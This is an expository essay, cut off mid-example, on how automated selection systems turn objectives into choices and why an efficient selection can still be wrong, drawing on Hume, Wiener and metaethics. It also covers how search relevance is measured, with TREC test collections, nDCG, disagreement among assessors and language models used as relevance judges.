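# Who decides what matters in automated selection, and how efficient selection can choose wrongly

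## How an automated selection system works

An automated selection system is a procedure, normally run by software, that scores or ranks a set of candidates and picks some of them. The candidates may be people, as when a bank chooses which applicants get a loan, or items, as when a search engine ranks web pages. Such systems exist because places, staff or time are scarce. A medical school has more applicants than places, a hospital can offer extra nursing to only some of its patients, and nobody can read every web page about mortgages. Choosing among candidates requires a *standard*, which is whatever makes one candidate a better choice than another. A selection has a standard even if nobody has written it down. An admissions officer who judges essays by feel is using one, though she might struggle to state it.

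The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) describes three ways of putting a standard into software. People can write the rule themselves and have the computer apply it. They can have a program imitate people's past decisions. Or they can choose an outcome they care about and use a statistical procedure to work out which candidates are likely to produce it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an imaginary college. The college could admit everyone who scores above a set mark on a test and has at least one extracurricular activity. It could train a model on its admissions officers' past decisions. Or it could predict each applicant's grade average at the end of the first year and admit those with the highest predictions.

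Selection programs were already imitating past human decisions in the 1980s. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes how a British medical school, to handle a large number of applications, built a program from the admission files of earlier years. The program reproduced the earlier selectors' choices, including their bias against women and people with an immigrant background.

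Prediction is the most ambitious of the three, because the people in charge supply only an *objective* instead of writing the rule or giving examples of it. An objective is a quantity for the system to maximize or minimize, such as the sales new staff bring in or the number of loans that go bad.

### From the pool to the selection

An invented small firm has two sales jobs to fill and a pool of five applicants, A to E. Somebody has already decided where to advertise, which minimum qualifications to require, and even what counts as a candidate. The college in Wang and colleagues' example, for instance, could rank high schools by how well their pupils are likely to do and admit students from the top schools. The candidates would then be schools, and a strong student at a weak school would never be considered.

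The firm next records facts about each candidate, called features. It records two: a mark out of ten on a sales test, and the distance in kilometres from the candidate's home to the office. From this point, the process uses nothing else about the five people. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) compares the data on past workers to a spreadsheet with a row for each worker, where people decide which columns are worth paying to collect and which ones the system may not use.

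Whether to consider how far someone lives from work is a real example of that decision. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), submitted to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes a company called Evolv that built tools for employers with high staff turnover. Evolv found that distance from work was one of the best predictors of who would quit, but left it out because where people live in the United States is often correlated with their race. Other companies had the same statistical finding and kept distance in, so the finding alone did not settle whether to use it.

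Then someone has to pick the *target variable*, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. A manager's colleagues will roughly understand her if she says she wants "good workers", but a statistical procedure requires a column of numbers. "Good worker" is a *construct*, an abstract quality that can be measured only indirectly, so the firm has to use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Zuiderveen Borgesius asks whether the good employee is the one who sells the most or the one who is never late. Performance reviews and months on the job before quitting are other candidates. Some constructs were created for the selection problem itself. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders came up with "creditworthiness" to decide whom to lend to, and that it is not a trait people simply have or lack.

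A proxy can also measure its construct badly, but even if the firm's records are sound, the choice of target matters a great deal. Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of police recruits. Some serving officers are good at making arrests and others at building rapport with the community. If the department trains its model to predict arrests, the model will rank highly the recruits who are likely to make many arrests, and the department will gradually fill with such officers. The department cannot tell from its personnel files whether the city wants this. Barocas and Selbst stress that somebody must make this choice, by defining "good" as a specific, measurable property, before the search for patterns can begin.

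Once the firm has chosen a target, it can train a model. It gathers records of past employees whose features and outcomes it knows, and a training procedure searches for a formula that uses a person's features, x, to predict the outcome, y. The prediction, r(x), is the person's *score*. Least squares, a common method, picks the formula that minimizes the sum of (r(x) − y)² over all the past cases. An applicant's score is therefore roughly the average outcome among past employees with similar features. The firm then checks the formula on past employees whose records it kept out of the training, because a formula can fit the cases it was trained on and fail on new ones.

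Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms. The "trainer" takes in past records and produces a formula. The "screener" is that formula, which takes in one applicant and returns one score. People choose the past cases, the outcome, the features the trainer may consider and the family of formulas it searches, such as straight-line ones or something more flexible. The trainer then calculates from the records how much weight each feature gets. If left-handed police officers have done neither better nor worse than right-handed ones, handedness gets no weight, whatever the programmer believes. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people often worry about this step and ask whether the programmer has ever served in a police force or lived in a rough neighbourhood. In their view, the question belongs earlier, with the choice of outcome and past cases.

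Suppose the firm trains two models on the same records, one for sales and one for length of stay, and gets these formulas:

- predicted first-year sales, in thousands of dollars = 40 + (20 × test mark) − distance
- predicted stay, in months = 36 + test mark − distance

The five applicants then come out as follows.

| Applicant | Test mark | Distance (km) | Predicted sales ($000) | Predicted stay (months) |
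|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 30 | 190 | 15 |
| B | 8 | 24 | 176 | 20 |
| C | 6 | 12 | 148 | 30 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 136 | 37 |
| E | 3 | 6 | 94 | 33 |

Selecting by predicted sales gives the jobs to A and B, while selecting by predicted stay gives them to D and E. The two models would choose different people even if they did equally well on the past employees held back for testing, or if every figure in the table came exactly true. The applicants and their recorded features are the same, so the choices differ only because somebody told the trainer to predict a different outcome.

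The firm might try to avoid choosing between first-year sales and length of stay by multiplying them, which gives total sales over the whole stay if sales hold steady at the first-year rate. D then comes first with about $419,000 and C second with $370,000, which is a third pair of winners. Total sales may well be a sensible target, but someone had to decide that a dollar in the third year counts as much as a dollar in the first, and that the cost of replacing people who leave does not count.

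To select candidates from their scores, the system needs a *threshold*, the score above which a candidate gets in. When the number of places is fixed, that number determines the threshold. If the firm ranks candidates by sales and has two jobs to fill, any threshold between 148 and 176 gives the same result. The human decision was to fund two jobs. When the number of places isn't fixed, people have to set the threshold themselves. For example, if the firm hired everyone likely to stay for at least two years, it would take C, D and E. Lenders and courts often work without a fixed number, and they set the threshold according to how much they mind each kind of mistake.

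Somebody also has to decide what happens when a score crosses the threshold. A spam filter acts on its scores without human review. In a bank, an employee may see the score and make the decision, though Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that such employees may simply follow the computer's recommendation.

Finally, the selection produces new data. If the firm hires A and B, then in a year or two it will have two more rows in its spreadsheet, but it will never find out how long D would have stayed. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. A trainer can use only cases whose outcomes somebody observed, and earlier selections determined which cases those are. Search engines have a related difficulty. They record which links people click and how long they spend on each page, and treat both as signs of relevance. But Barocas and colleagues observe that a reader may click the first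 link simply because it is first. The old ranking therefore affects the evidence for the new one. Here too, people have to decide which reactions to record and how far to correct them for position.

### Selecting information and selecting people

A search engine and a hiring tool follow the same steps, but the stakes differ. A system that selects information chooses among pages, posts or videos on behalf of a reader. The best page for one query may be useless for another, so the system has to judge how well each item fits the reader. The result is usually a ranking, and a page in four-hundredth place is still available to anyone patient enough to reach it. In *The Relevance of Algorithms*, Gillespie (2014) examines this kind of selection, treating algorithms as a way of settling what information counts as most relevant to us, and sets out to uncover the human and institutional choices behind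 them.

When a system selects people, the candidates want a high score if selection brings a benefit, such as a job, a loan or a place on a course, and a low score if it brings a burden, such as a tax audit or detention before trial. Statistical vocabulary is unhelpful here because statisticians commonly call the unwanted outcome "positive" when the task is to find high-risk people. A "positive" prediction for a loan applicant can therefore mean that the model predicts she will default.

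A selection system that is retrained often is harder to examine later. A firm that hires a few dozen people a year can keep its trainer, screener and records on file for an outsider to examine. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that in web search and online advertising, new training data arrive so fast that the trainer constantly produces new screeners, and the company may not store enough information to reconstruct the one that ranked a given page at a given time.

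The distinction between the two is not always clear. A recruiter who searches a professional network gets a list of results, as she would from a search engine, but the results are people who might want a job.

### Two meanings of "efficient"

People who call a selection system efficient may mean that it is cheap and fast, processing ten thousand applications overnight with no staff. Or they may mean that it achieves much of its objective, such as picking people who sell more than the people it turns away. Vendors often claim both, but a system can have either quality without the other.

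Wang and colleagues' work illustrates both cases. A program that imitates doctors' readings of medical images is more consistent than the doctors and saves some of the cost of employing them, though they must still supply the examples. But if an image contains signs of disease that no doctor can see, the doctors will have labelled it healthy, and a program trained on their labels will miss those signs. Wang and colleagues also cite work showing that, across a range of tasks, a well-designed numerical formula is about as accurate as a machine-learning model and simple enough to work out by hand. An office could use such a formula without automation and still achieve most of its objective.

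Drawing two of the five applicants' names from a hat takes a minute and costs almost nothing. On average, it would give the firm a pair with first-year sales of about $298,000, or 81 percent of the $366,000 from A and B, the best possible pair. A month of paid trial work for all five might identify A and B without any model, but it would cost much more.

How much a selection achieves also depends on the objective it is measured against. Hiring A and B yields the most sales possible from two hires, but their combined service is 35 months, half of the 70 months that D and E would give. D and E, the best choice for length of stay, would bring in 63 percent of the maximum sales.

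## Can an efficient selection be wrong?

A hypothetical university ranks its applicants by how much they and their families will donate over the next thirty years, and admits from the top of the list. Every forecast proves correct, and no other set of students would have brought in more money. The last place goes to an applicant whose family will give $2 million and who will barely pass his exams. The next applicant on the list would have given $400 and been the best mathematician of her year. Many people would say that the university chose the wrong person, even though its system fully achieved its objective.

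The reasoning behind that reaction has three premises:

1. A selection is efficient to the extent that it achieves the objective somebody set for it.
2. That objective can differ from the standard that ought to guide the choice, by enough to pick different candidates.
3. A selection is right or wrong according to the standard that ought to guide it.

So an efficient selection can be wrong. The first premise only defines "efficient", and it excludes the word's other meaning, cheap and fast. The words "by enough to pick different candidates" matter because two objectives can produce the same winners. The firm with two sales jobs would hire A and B whether it ranked applicants by predicted sales or by test mark alone. Likewise, if the richest applicants were also the most able, ranking by donations would pick the right students for a bad reason.

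The argument shows only that an efficient selection can be wrong. To call a particular selection wrong, a critic still has to say which standard should have guided it.

### Where the argument comes from

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic account of why calculation cannot determine which goals to pursue. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued that reasoning can teach people what causes what but cannot by itself make them want anything, and concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". For example, a merchant adds up his accounts to find out what sum will pay his debt, but the total matters to him only if he wants to pay it.

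In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume traces a man's reasons for exercising until they run out. The man exercises to stay healthy, and he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. Similarly, a training procedure can find the applicants who will bring in donations, but the objective of getting donations has to come from the university's trustees.

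Hume's position also implies that the trustees are not being unreasonable. He thought a desire was unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief or if the person chose means that would not achieve the end. Trustees who want money above all and have perfect forecasts make neither mistake. That does not mean Hume would have approved of them. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, he argues that condemnation comes from feeling, in particular a feeling for the happiness of mankind, while reason works out which practices promote that happiness. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) accordingly warns against reading his line that reason is the slave of the passions as moral scepticism.

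Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, applied a similar thought to machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The factory makes far more bottles than it can sell, and the owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns military strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country wants, the machine may win on points while the country is destroyed.

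Wiener compared such machines to the magic in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for his son's death in factory machinery. A large part of his worry was speed, since a fast machine may finish before anybody understands what it is doing. He wrote that people who cannot intervene in time had better make sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The Marginalian (2019) quotes a similar passage from 1964, in which he describes a machine "of which we must ask the right questions in advance".

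Statisticians call a similar mistake an error of the third kind. Their textbooks distinguish two errors in testing a hypothesis: finding an effect that does not exist and missing one that does. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". In one of his examples, a geneticist wanted to compare the mutations caused by gamma rays with those caused by neutrons. His neutron source also gave off gamma rays, about 7 percent of the total, so he reduced the neutron doses by 7 percent before giving his figures to a statistician. The statistician fitted a line to each set of figures and tested the difference between the slopes, as asked. But the geneticist had removed the gamma rays from the dose without removing the mutations they caused, so the test, though correctly calculated, did not make the comparison he needed.

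Kimball blamed poor communication, because the statistician should have asked what the correction was. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* describes the error as the right answer to the wrong "question". It puts some of the blame on statisticians who replace a researcher's question with one that is easier to handle mathematically. An employer who predicts sales because they are easy to count does much the same.

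Kimball's geneticist and Wiener's factory owner would agree, once they had the facts, that something had gone wrong, but the university's trustees would not, because they wanted the money and got it. Wiener and Kimball therefore support the claim that an objective can miss the purpose of the person who set it. The complaint against the trustees is about the purpose itself, so it needs a different defence.

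### Four ways of being wrong

If the university drops the donation rule and tries to admit the most able applicants, it can still misjudge how able they are. Phillips-Brown (2024) mentions a real case in *Algorithmic neutrality*, a philosophical study of what it would take for an algorithm to be neutral. An algorithm that the UK used in 2020 systematically underestimated the ability of students from publicly funded schools. Such misprediction of the target is a failure of efficiency, so even somebody who cares only about the objective has a reason to fix it, and better data or a better model might help.

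The university that ranks applicants by expected donations has the wrong target, so better data would not help. Accuracy arguably makes its choices worse, because perfect forecasts eliminate the mistakes through which it would have admitted a few brilliant students from poor families.

Phillips-Brown describes a real selection with the same fault. In December 2016, the top Google result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a page from Stormfront, a neo-Nazi group, that claimed to give reasons why it did not happen. Google responded that its algorithms use hundreds of factors to calculate how relevant a page is to a query. Phillips-Brown accepts that the page was relevant, since a denial that something happened bears on whether it happened. He therefore argues that the result was correct for a search engine that aims only at relevance. Google later demoted the page because it was false, which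 in effect made truth one of the engine's aims.

Users of a system can also weigh its errors wrongly, even if its target is sound and its predictions are accurate. Phillips-Brown imagines an algorithm that estimates how likely a child in foster care is to suffer abuse if returned to the original family. He asks whether "high risk" should begin at 10 percent, 20, 21 or 50. The predictions cannot determine the threshold, because it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

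Suppose that sending a child home to abuse is k times as bad as keeping a child in care who would have been safe at home. If the probability of abuse is p, the expected harm is k × p from sending the child home and 1 − p from keeping the child in care. These are equal when p = 1/(k + 1). A threshold of 50 percent is therefore right only if the two mistakes are equally bad, 20 percent if sending a child home to abuse is four times as bad, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad. If nine is the right figure and the agency uses a threshold of 50 percent, it will send home many children whom it ought to keep in care, even if every probability is accurate. The donations university avoids this problem only because its forecasts are never wrong, so it has no mistakes to weigh.

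Finally, somebody may select without the right to do so. If a hospital porter broke into the waiting-list software and reordered the patients exactly by medical need, every patient would be in the right place, but the porter would have had no authority to put them there. This objection is about legitimacy and is separate from the three-premise argument, which judges a selection by whom it picks.

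### The operator who sets his own objective

An operator may deny that his objective can differ from the right standard. He might argue that the system is his, so the objective he sets is the only standard it has to meet. If he were right, a selection that achieved its objective could never pick the wrong candidates.

Phillips-Brown answers that a system can have several aims at once. The *intended* aim is what the operator wants the system to do, and the *stated* aim is what the operator tells people it does. There may also be a *legally required* aim. Phillips-Brown also allows for a *constitutive* aim, which systems of that kind have whatever their operators want, and credits the idea to the philosopher Munton's work on search engines.

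Phillips-Brown's main example is a search engine whose operator claims to rank pages by relevance but secretly serves a political party, the S Party. When the engine buries a relevant page because it would embarrass the party, it works as the operator intended, but the public and the party's rivals can complain that it does not do what he said it would. Relevance may not settle the order of some pages, as Phillips-Brown argues, but it does not permit the operator to bury a highly relevant exposé about a politician he likes.

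The same engine can also fail its intended aim. Suppose its developers protect the party's female members less carefully than its male ones, so more of the damaging pages about women get through. Those women can complain that the engine is not serving the party's interests properly. An outsider might be pleased, because the engine returns more relevant results than it would if it protected all members equally.

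Legal duties limit the operator more directly. Phillips-Brown imagines a law that requires an agency to distribute vaccines among provinces to save the most lives, and officials who withhold doses from provinces run by a rival party. The officials can hardly defend themselves by saying they had set a different objective. In 2017, the EU fined Google €2.42 billion for ranking Google Shopping higher in search results than it deserved relative to rival comparison sites.

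The operator's reply therefore fails if he has told people something else, if the law requires something else, or if, like the factory owner, he wanted something else himself. But a selection is not wrong merely because its objective differs from some other aim. According to Phillips-Brown, it is worth preventing outside values from overriding an aim only to the extent that the aim is worth pursuing. Many people, for example, would be happy to see the engine fail at the S Party's intended aim.

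If the trustees publish the donation rule in the prospectus, break no law, and want exactly the students they get, their objective matches the stated, intended and legally required aims. A critic then has to appeal either to a constitutive aim of university admissions or to a standard from outside the university.

### What makes a standard the right one

The third premise assumes that some standard ought to guide the choice. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what, if anything, makes such a claim true. The answer partly determines what a critic can say about the candid trustees.

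On the simplest form of *subjectivism*, a person who calls a selection wrong is reporting that she disapproves of it. The rejected mathematician can therefore truthfully call the selection wrong while a trustee truthfully calls it right, because each is describing their own attitude. Hume's view depends less on who is speaking. He defined virtue as whatever gives "to a spectator the pleasing sentiment of approbation", and thought people should establish all the facts before they judge. A follower of Hume can say that an informed spectator who cares about human happiness would disapprove of the donation rule. That claim about human psychology could be false, since the spectator might approve if the donations paid for a cancer ward.

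For a *relativist*, the standard comes from the moral code of a group. The selection is wrong relative to the code of the university's country if people there regard places as a reward for ability, and acceptable if they accept that rich families buy places. In the second case, a foreign critic can say only that the selection breaks her own code. The relativist also has to decide which group counts, since the trustees, the lecturers and the taxpayers may have different codes. If the country's code permits the sale of places, a local reformer who objects seems to be mistaken by definition, unless she can show that the practice conflicts with another part of the code.

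Some philosophers appeal instead to *idealised preferences*, meaning what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly about them. The critic can then say that the trustees are wrong by their own standards if they would give up the rule after, say, following the lives of the students they rejected. But a well-informed, consistent trustee might care only about the endowment and keep the rule. Hume claimed that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. The critic could turn to the informed preferences of the applicants or the public, but then she has to explain why theirs count and how to combine them when they conflict.

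*Constitutivism* is the view that some activities come with standards that apply to anyone who engages in them. Somebody who moves chess pieces around to make pretty patterns is playing chess badly, or not playing it. If admitting students to a university essentially means choosing people who will learn there, then the trustees are bad at admissions, however good they are at raising money and whatever they intended or wrote in the prospectus. The trustees might answer that they are not doing admissions in that sense, but running a fundraising club that hands out degrees. This seems to me to escape the constitutive criticism, but if they go on calling the club a university because the name attracts students, they are misstating its aim after all.

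*Moral realists* believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. A realist can say that the donation rule is wrong even if the trustees, the rejected applicants and the whole country approve of it after full reflection. Versions of this view existed in and before Hume's time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* says that rationalists such as Clarke took moral standards to be requirements of reason, while Pufendorf traced moral obligation to God's will. On either account, the trustees cannot change the standard by voting on it.

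But realism alone does not establish which standard is right. A realist who believes universities should do as much good as possible might support the donation rule if the money paid for research that saved enough lives. A realist who believes places should go to the most able applicants would have to argue for that, probably with the same arguments as everybody else.

The *error theory* is the hardest case for the third premise. It holds that people who make moral judgments are claiming to describe objective values, but no such values exist, so their judgments are false. The name comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, whose book *Ethics* (1977) opens with the thesis that there are no objective values. A critic cannot refute him by pointing out that ordinary people talk as if such values existed. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Mackie thought that analyzing moral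 language could reveal what its users believe, but that those beliefs might be false.

If the error theory is true, nobody can correctly say that the donation rule violates an objective moral standard or that such a standard supports the trustees. The argument from efficiency then cannot establish its conclusion in the moral sense, because no standard objectively ought to guide the choice.

Mackie did not think that this made all evaluation false or pointless. Judges at a skating competition or a flower show work from agreed standards, and once those standards are definite enough, how well a contestant meets them is a matter of fact. The choice of standards is the subjective part. Mizzoni, in *Moral Realism, Objective Values And J.L. Mackie*, notes that Mackie also wanted to show how ordinary moral thinking could succeed without objective values. Philosophers dispute whether he was an error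 theorist. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he was not a moral nihilist of any kind, and Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, also defends an unorthodox reading of Mackie's book.

### Criticisms that hold on every view

Mackie's point about skating judges also applies to selection systems. An error theorist and a realist can agree that the university gave its last place to the wrong applicant by the standard of mathematical ability. They can also agree about whether the system achieves its objective and whether the selection breaks the law. If the prospectus promises places to the most able applicants but the system ranks them by donations, the prospectus is false on all six views. If an applicant paid a fee because she believed the prospectus, she can state her grievance without any theory of value.

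A critic can also ask what the trustees want the money for. Suppose they want to improve teaching, but the richest families will pay only for a stadium. The donation forecasts are still flawless, but the trustees have chosen a means that does not serve their end, one of the two mistakes that Hume thought reason could correct. They cannot defend that choice on any of the six views.

The views differ on what follows from such facts. Trustees who do not care about mathematical ability can admit that they failed by that standard and carry on. Hume observed that people indifferent to an end will be equally indifferent to the means. A realist will answer that the trustees ought to care, and an error theorist will deny that any objective value supports that "ought". Mackie held that this difference was real even if people's concerns stayed exactly the same, because some of those concerns would be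 validated only if there were objective values.

But the disagreement matters only for trustees who have published their rule, obeyed the law, understood the results and still want them. A critic does not need to settle it to make a case against an operator who has misled applicants or misunderstood his own objective.

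## What makes a result relevant

In 2018, when members of the US Congress accused Google of political bias, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answered that the company gives users the most relevant information and that this was "our true north". Phillips-Brown quotes him because relevance is the usual answer to what a search engine is for. People can judge an operator who gives that answer by whether its engine puts the more relevant page first, but only if they know what relevance is and how to measure it.

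### Topic, usefulness and grades

Under the oldest definition, a document is relevant if it addresses the topic of the searcher's question, wholly or in part. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, finds this assumption in the earliest tests of library catalogues in the 1950s and in most of the work that followed.

Cooper, an early critic, objected that a document can match the topic and still be useless. A patient who looks up a drug's side effects may find a leaflet that was written before anyone knew about the most serious one. Cooper wanted to consider how credible and recent a document is, and later added how well it is written. Usefulness also depends on what the reader has already seen. Goffman, another early researcher, pointed out that a document may not be relevant to someone who has just read the same information elsewhere.

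In practice, researchers mostly let a person decide which results are relevant. An assessor reads each document alongside the query and grades it, for example from 0 for "non-relevant" to 3 for "perfectly relevant". Researchers then treat that grade as the document's relevance for the experiment. They may instruct assessors to judge whether a document matches the query's topic or whether it is useful, but an assessor often has to imagine the person who typed the query.

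### From grades to a score

In the 1960s, Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at Cranfield in England, built the model for most later tests. He took 1,400 papers from the reference lists of about 200 recent ones, mostly on aeronautics, and asked the recent papers' authors to write down the question each paper addressed. The authors then graded the papers they had cited on a five-point scale for relevance to that question. Cleverdon's students checked every paper in the collection against every question and asked the authors about any relevant ones they seemed to have missed.

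This gave him a *test collection*: a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and a record of which documents are relevant to each query. Anybody with a search program can run the queries and see how many of the relevant documents it finds.

Nobody can read a million documents for every query, so the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST has run since 1992, uses a shortcut called pooling. Research groups run the queries on their own systems and submit the results. In TREC's early years, NIST merged the top 100 documents from each list, and an assessor, generally the person who wrote the query, judged only those. Even so, assessors read an average of 1,464 documents per query. A document that no participating system finds counts as irrelevant by default.

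To turn the grades into a single number, researchers often use *discounted cumulative gain* (DCG). It adds up the grades of the first k results, after dividing each grade by a number that grows with the result's position:

DCG = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + … + gₖ/log₂(k + 1)

Here g₁ is the grade of the first result, g₂ that of the second, and so on. The first result counts in full, the second for 63 percent of its grade and the third for half, on the assumption that readers get less from documents lower in the list. Dividing the total by the DCG of the best possible order gives a normalized score, nDCG, between 0 and 1.

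Suppose one engine returns pages P, Q and R in that order, and another returns R, P and Q. An assessor gives P a 3, Q a 0 and R a 2. The first engine's DCG is 3 + 0 + 2/2 = 4. The best order would have been P, R and Q, with a DCG of 3 + 2/1.58 = 4.26, so the engine's nDCG is 0.94. A second assessor thinks R deserves the 3 and P only a 1.

| | Engine 1 (P, Q, R) | Engine 2 (R, P, Q) |
|---|---|---|
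| First assessor's grades | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Second assessor's grades | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Engine 1 scores slightly higher with the first assessor's grades, and Engine 2 scores much higher with the second assessor's. The formula also involves choices. A common version replaces each grade g with 2ᵍ − 1, which makes a 3 worth seven times as much as a 1 instead of three times. The assessors' grades don't determine which version is right.

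### How far assessors disagree

Assessors often disagree about relevance. In the 1950s, two groups tested their rival library catalogues on the same 98 requests, and each group judged relevance for itself. They interpreted the requests so differently that their judgments hardly matched, and one group was more generous than the other.

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested how much such differences matter. For 48 TREC queries, she had three independent sets of judgments. She scored the competing systems with many combinations of these judgments, ranked the systems from best to worst each time, and compared the rankings using a statistic called Kendall's tau:

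τ = 2(C − D) / n(n − 1)

In this formula, n is the number of systems, C is the number of pairs of systems that come in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number that come in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and reversed ones a tau of −1. NIST gives the mean as 0.938, so changing assessors reversed about 3 in every 100 pairs of systems. Voorhees suggested treating two rankings as equivalent if their tau is at least 0.9.

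Yet the assessors' judgments of single documents overlapped by only about 0.4, where 1 would be full agreement (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025, *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*). Lesk and Salton had found the same combination in the 1960s. Their explanation, as Sanderson describes it, was that assessors disagreed mostly about documents far down the list, while scores depend mostly on those at the top. Averaging over queries also helps, because an assessor who favours Engine 2 on one query may favour Engine 1 on the next.

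This stability does not extend to all assessors. Sanderson describes a study by Bailey and colleagues in which subject experts produced similar rankings of systems whether or not they knew the documents closely, but assessors who were not subject experts produced a different ranking.

Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's experiment on a 2019 TREC collection. Its queries come from Bing's search logs and have no description of what the searcher wanted. Eight academics regraded the documents, with two academics assigned to each query. Their overlap with the official judgments on a four-grade scale was between 0.11 and 0.19, but the mean tau between the official ranking of systems and the new rankings was about 0.9.

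Some systems did move a good deal, especially those that use large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text) or learned to imitate them. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against one set of official judgments have fitted search systems to those assessors' opinions. To estimate how high a fair score could go, they treated the new assessors' combined grades as a search engine's ranking. That ranking scored an nDCG of 0.81 against the official judgments, and the best systems already reach 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored much higher might only be better at matching the official assessors' opinions.

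In her slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees accepts that relevance is "highly subjective" but replies that a test collection only has to show which of two systems is better. That is a good answer for an engineer choosing between Engine 1 and Engine 2, but it doesn't help the owner of page R, who wants to know whether R belongs in first place or third. Assessors can agree on the order of engines, averaged over fifty queries, without agreeing on the order of pages for any single query.

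### Language models as assessors

Human assessors are slow and expensive, so researchers and companies increasingly use language models to grade relevance. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) notes that Microsoft already does this on an industrial scale for Bing. It adds that earlier studies usually found a rank correlation (tau) above 0.85 between system rankings based on human grades and those based on machine grades, although the models tended to give higher grades.

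So the models behave rather like Voorhees's assessors. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tested how well programs that normally reorder search results can grade documents. On four TREC collections, the closest matches to the human ranking of systems had a tau of between 0.84 and 0.94. On single documents, the best agreement with TREC's assessors on the 2022 collection was 0.425, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) suggests that language models differ mainly in how relevant a document must be for them to label it relevant, which changes the labels without favouring particular systems.

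When a model and a human judge disagree, the human may be the one who is wrong. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) examined a related task, judging whether a cited source supports an answer. Human judges who worked from scratch gave the same label as the model GPT-4o in 56 percent of cases. Another person who reviewed the disagreements agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge. Agreement between the judges and the model rose to 72 percent when the judges started from the model's labels and corrected them. Starting from those labels may have led the judges to miss more of the model's errors, or to make fewer of their own.

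A bigger problem arises when the same model both ranks the pages and grades the ranking. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) demonstrates this with 60 systems from a TREC competition. A language-model judge, Umbrela, put the original systems in nearly the same order as human judges did. After Umbrela was also used to reorder each system's results, 18 percent of the pairs of systems came out in the opposite order from the human ranking, and tau among the top 20 systems fell to 0.44. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) also found that language-model judges favour search systems built on language models. If a model overrates a certain kind of page, a system that uses the model will put those pages first, and the model will then grade that ranking too highly.

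The choice of model can matter too. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five language models' rankings of nine AI systems with rankings from human votes. The models judged answers instead of web pages. The threshold for success, set in advance, was a tau of 0.8. The five models ranged from 0.167 to 0.889, with a median of 0.667. Tau is a coarse measure with only nine systems, and the study could not distinguish systematic errors from random ones.

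### Effect against effort

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's book *Relevance* (1986) tries to explain how people in conversation work out what others mean. In their account, information is relevant to a person if it changes what that person believes, by supporting a new conclusion, strengthening an existing belief or overturning one. Its relevance increases with the size of this effect and decreases with the mental effort needed to get the information.

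A traveller about to leave home for the 9:15 train looks it up. A notice that the train is cancelled changes her plans at once. A full-day timetable from which she could work out the cancellation has the same effect but takes more effort, so it is less relevant. A history of the railway matches her topic but changes nothing she cares about. If a neighbour has already told her about the cancellation, the notice is hardly relevant either.

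On this view, relevance depends on what one person believes at one moment. A TREC assessor who isn't catching a train can only guess how a result would affect someone who is. The discount in DCG partly accounts for effort, since a reader has to work through the first nine results to reach the tenth, but the discount is the same for every reader.

By Sperber and Wilson's definition, when two pieces of information have the same effect, the one that takes less effort is more relevant. But they didn't claim that the definition could rank everything. The traveller might learn far more from a forty-page report on why the line keeps failing than from the notice, but the report would take her an hour to read. The definition gives no way to weigh the extra effect against the extra effort.

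### Why relevance can leave the order open

Phillips-Brown builds a general argument from this difficulty, starting with intelligence. Jack is quicker-witted than Nashid but worse at mathematics, and there may be no good answer to which of them is more intelligent. Quick wit and mathematical ability are both dimensions of intelligence, so an overall comparison needs a weight for each. If no set of weights is the correct one, then neither man is more intelligent, and they are not equally intelligent either. Philosophers call such cases *incomparable*.

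Phillips-Brown argues that relevance works the same way. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form, then discusses forest fires and Hurricane Hortense, which killed few people and was otherwise unremarkable. Another page says only a little about how hurricanes form, but it covers tornadoes and Hurricane Katrina. The first page gives more information about what a hurricane is. But tornadoes are more like hurricanes than forest fires are, and people discuss Katrina more often than Hortense. Phillips-Brown counts aboutness, popularity, similarity and informativeness as dimensions of relevance, and says there are no doubt more.

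An example with two dimensions shows the effect of the weights. Suppose one page scores 0.9 for aboutness and 0.2 for popularity, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7.

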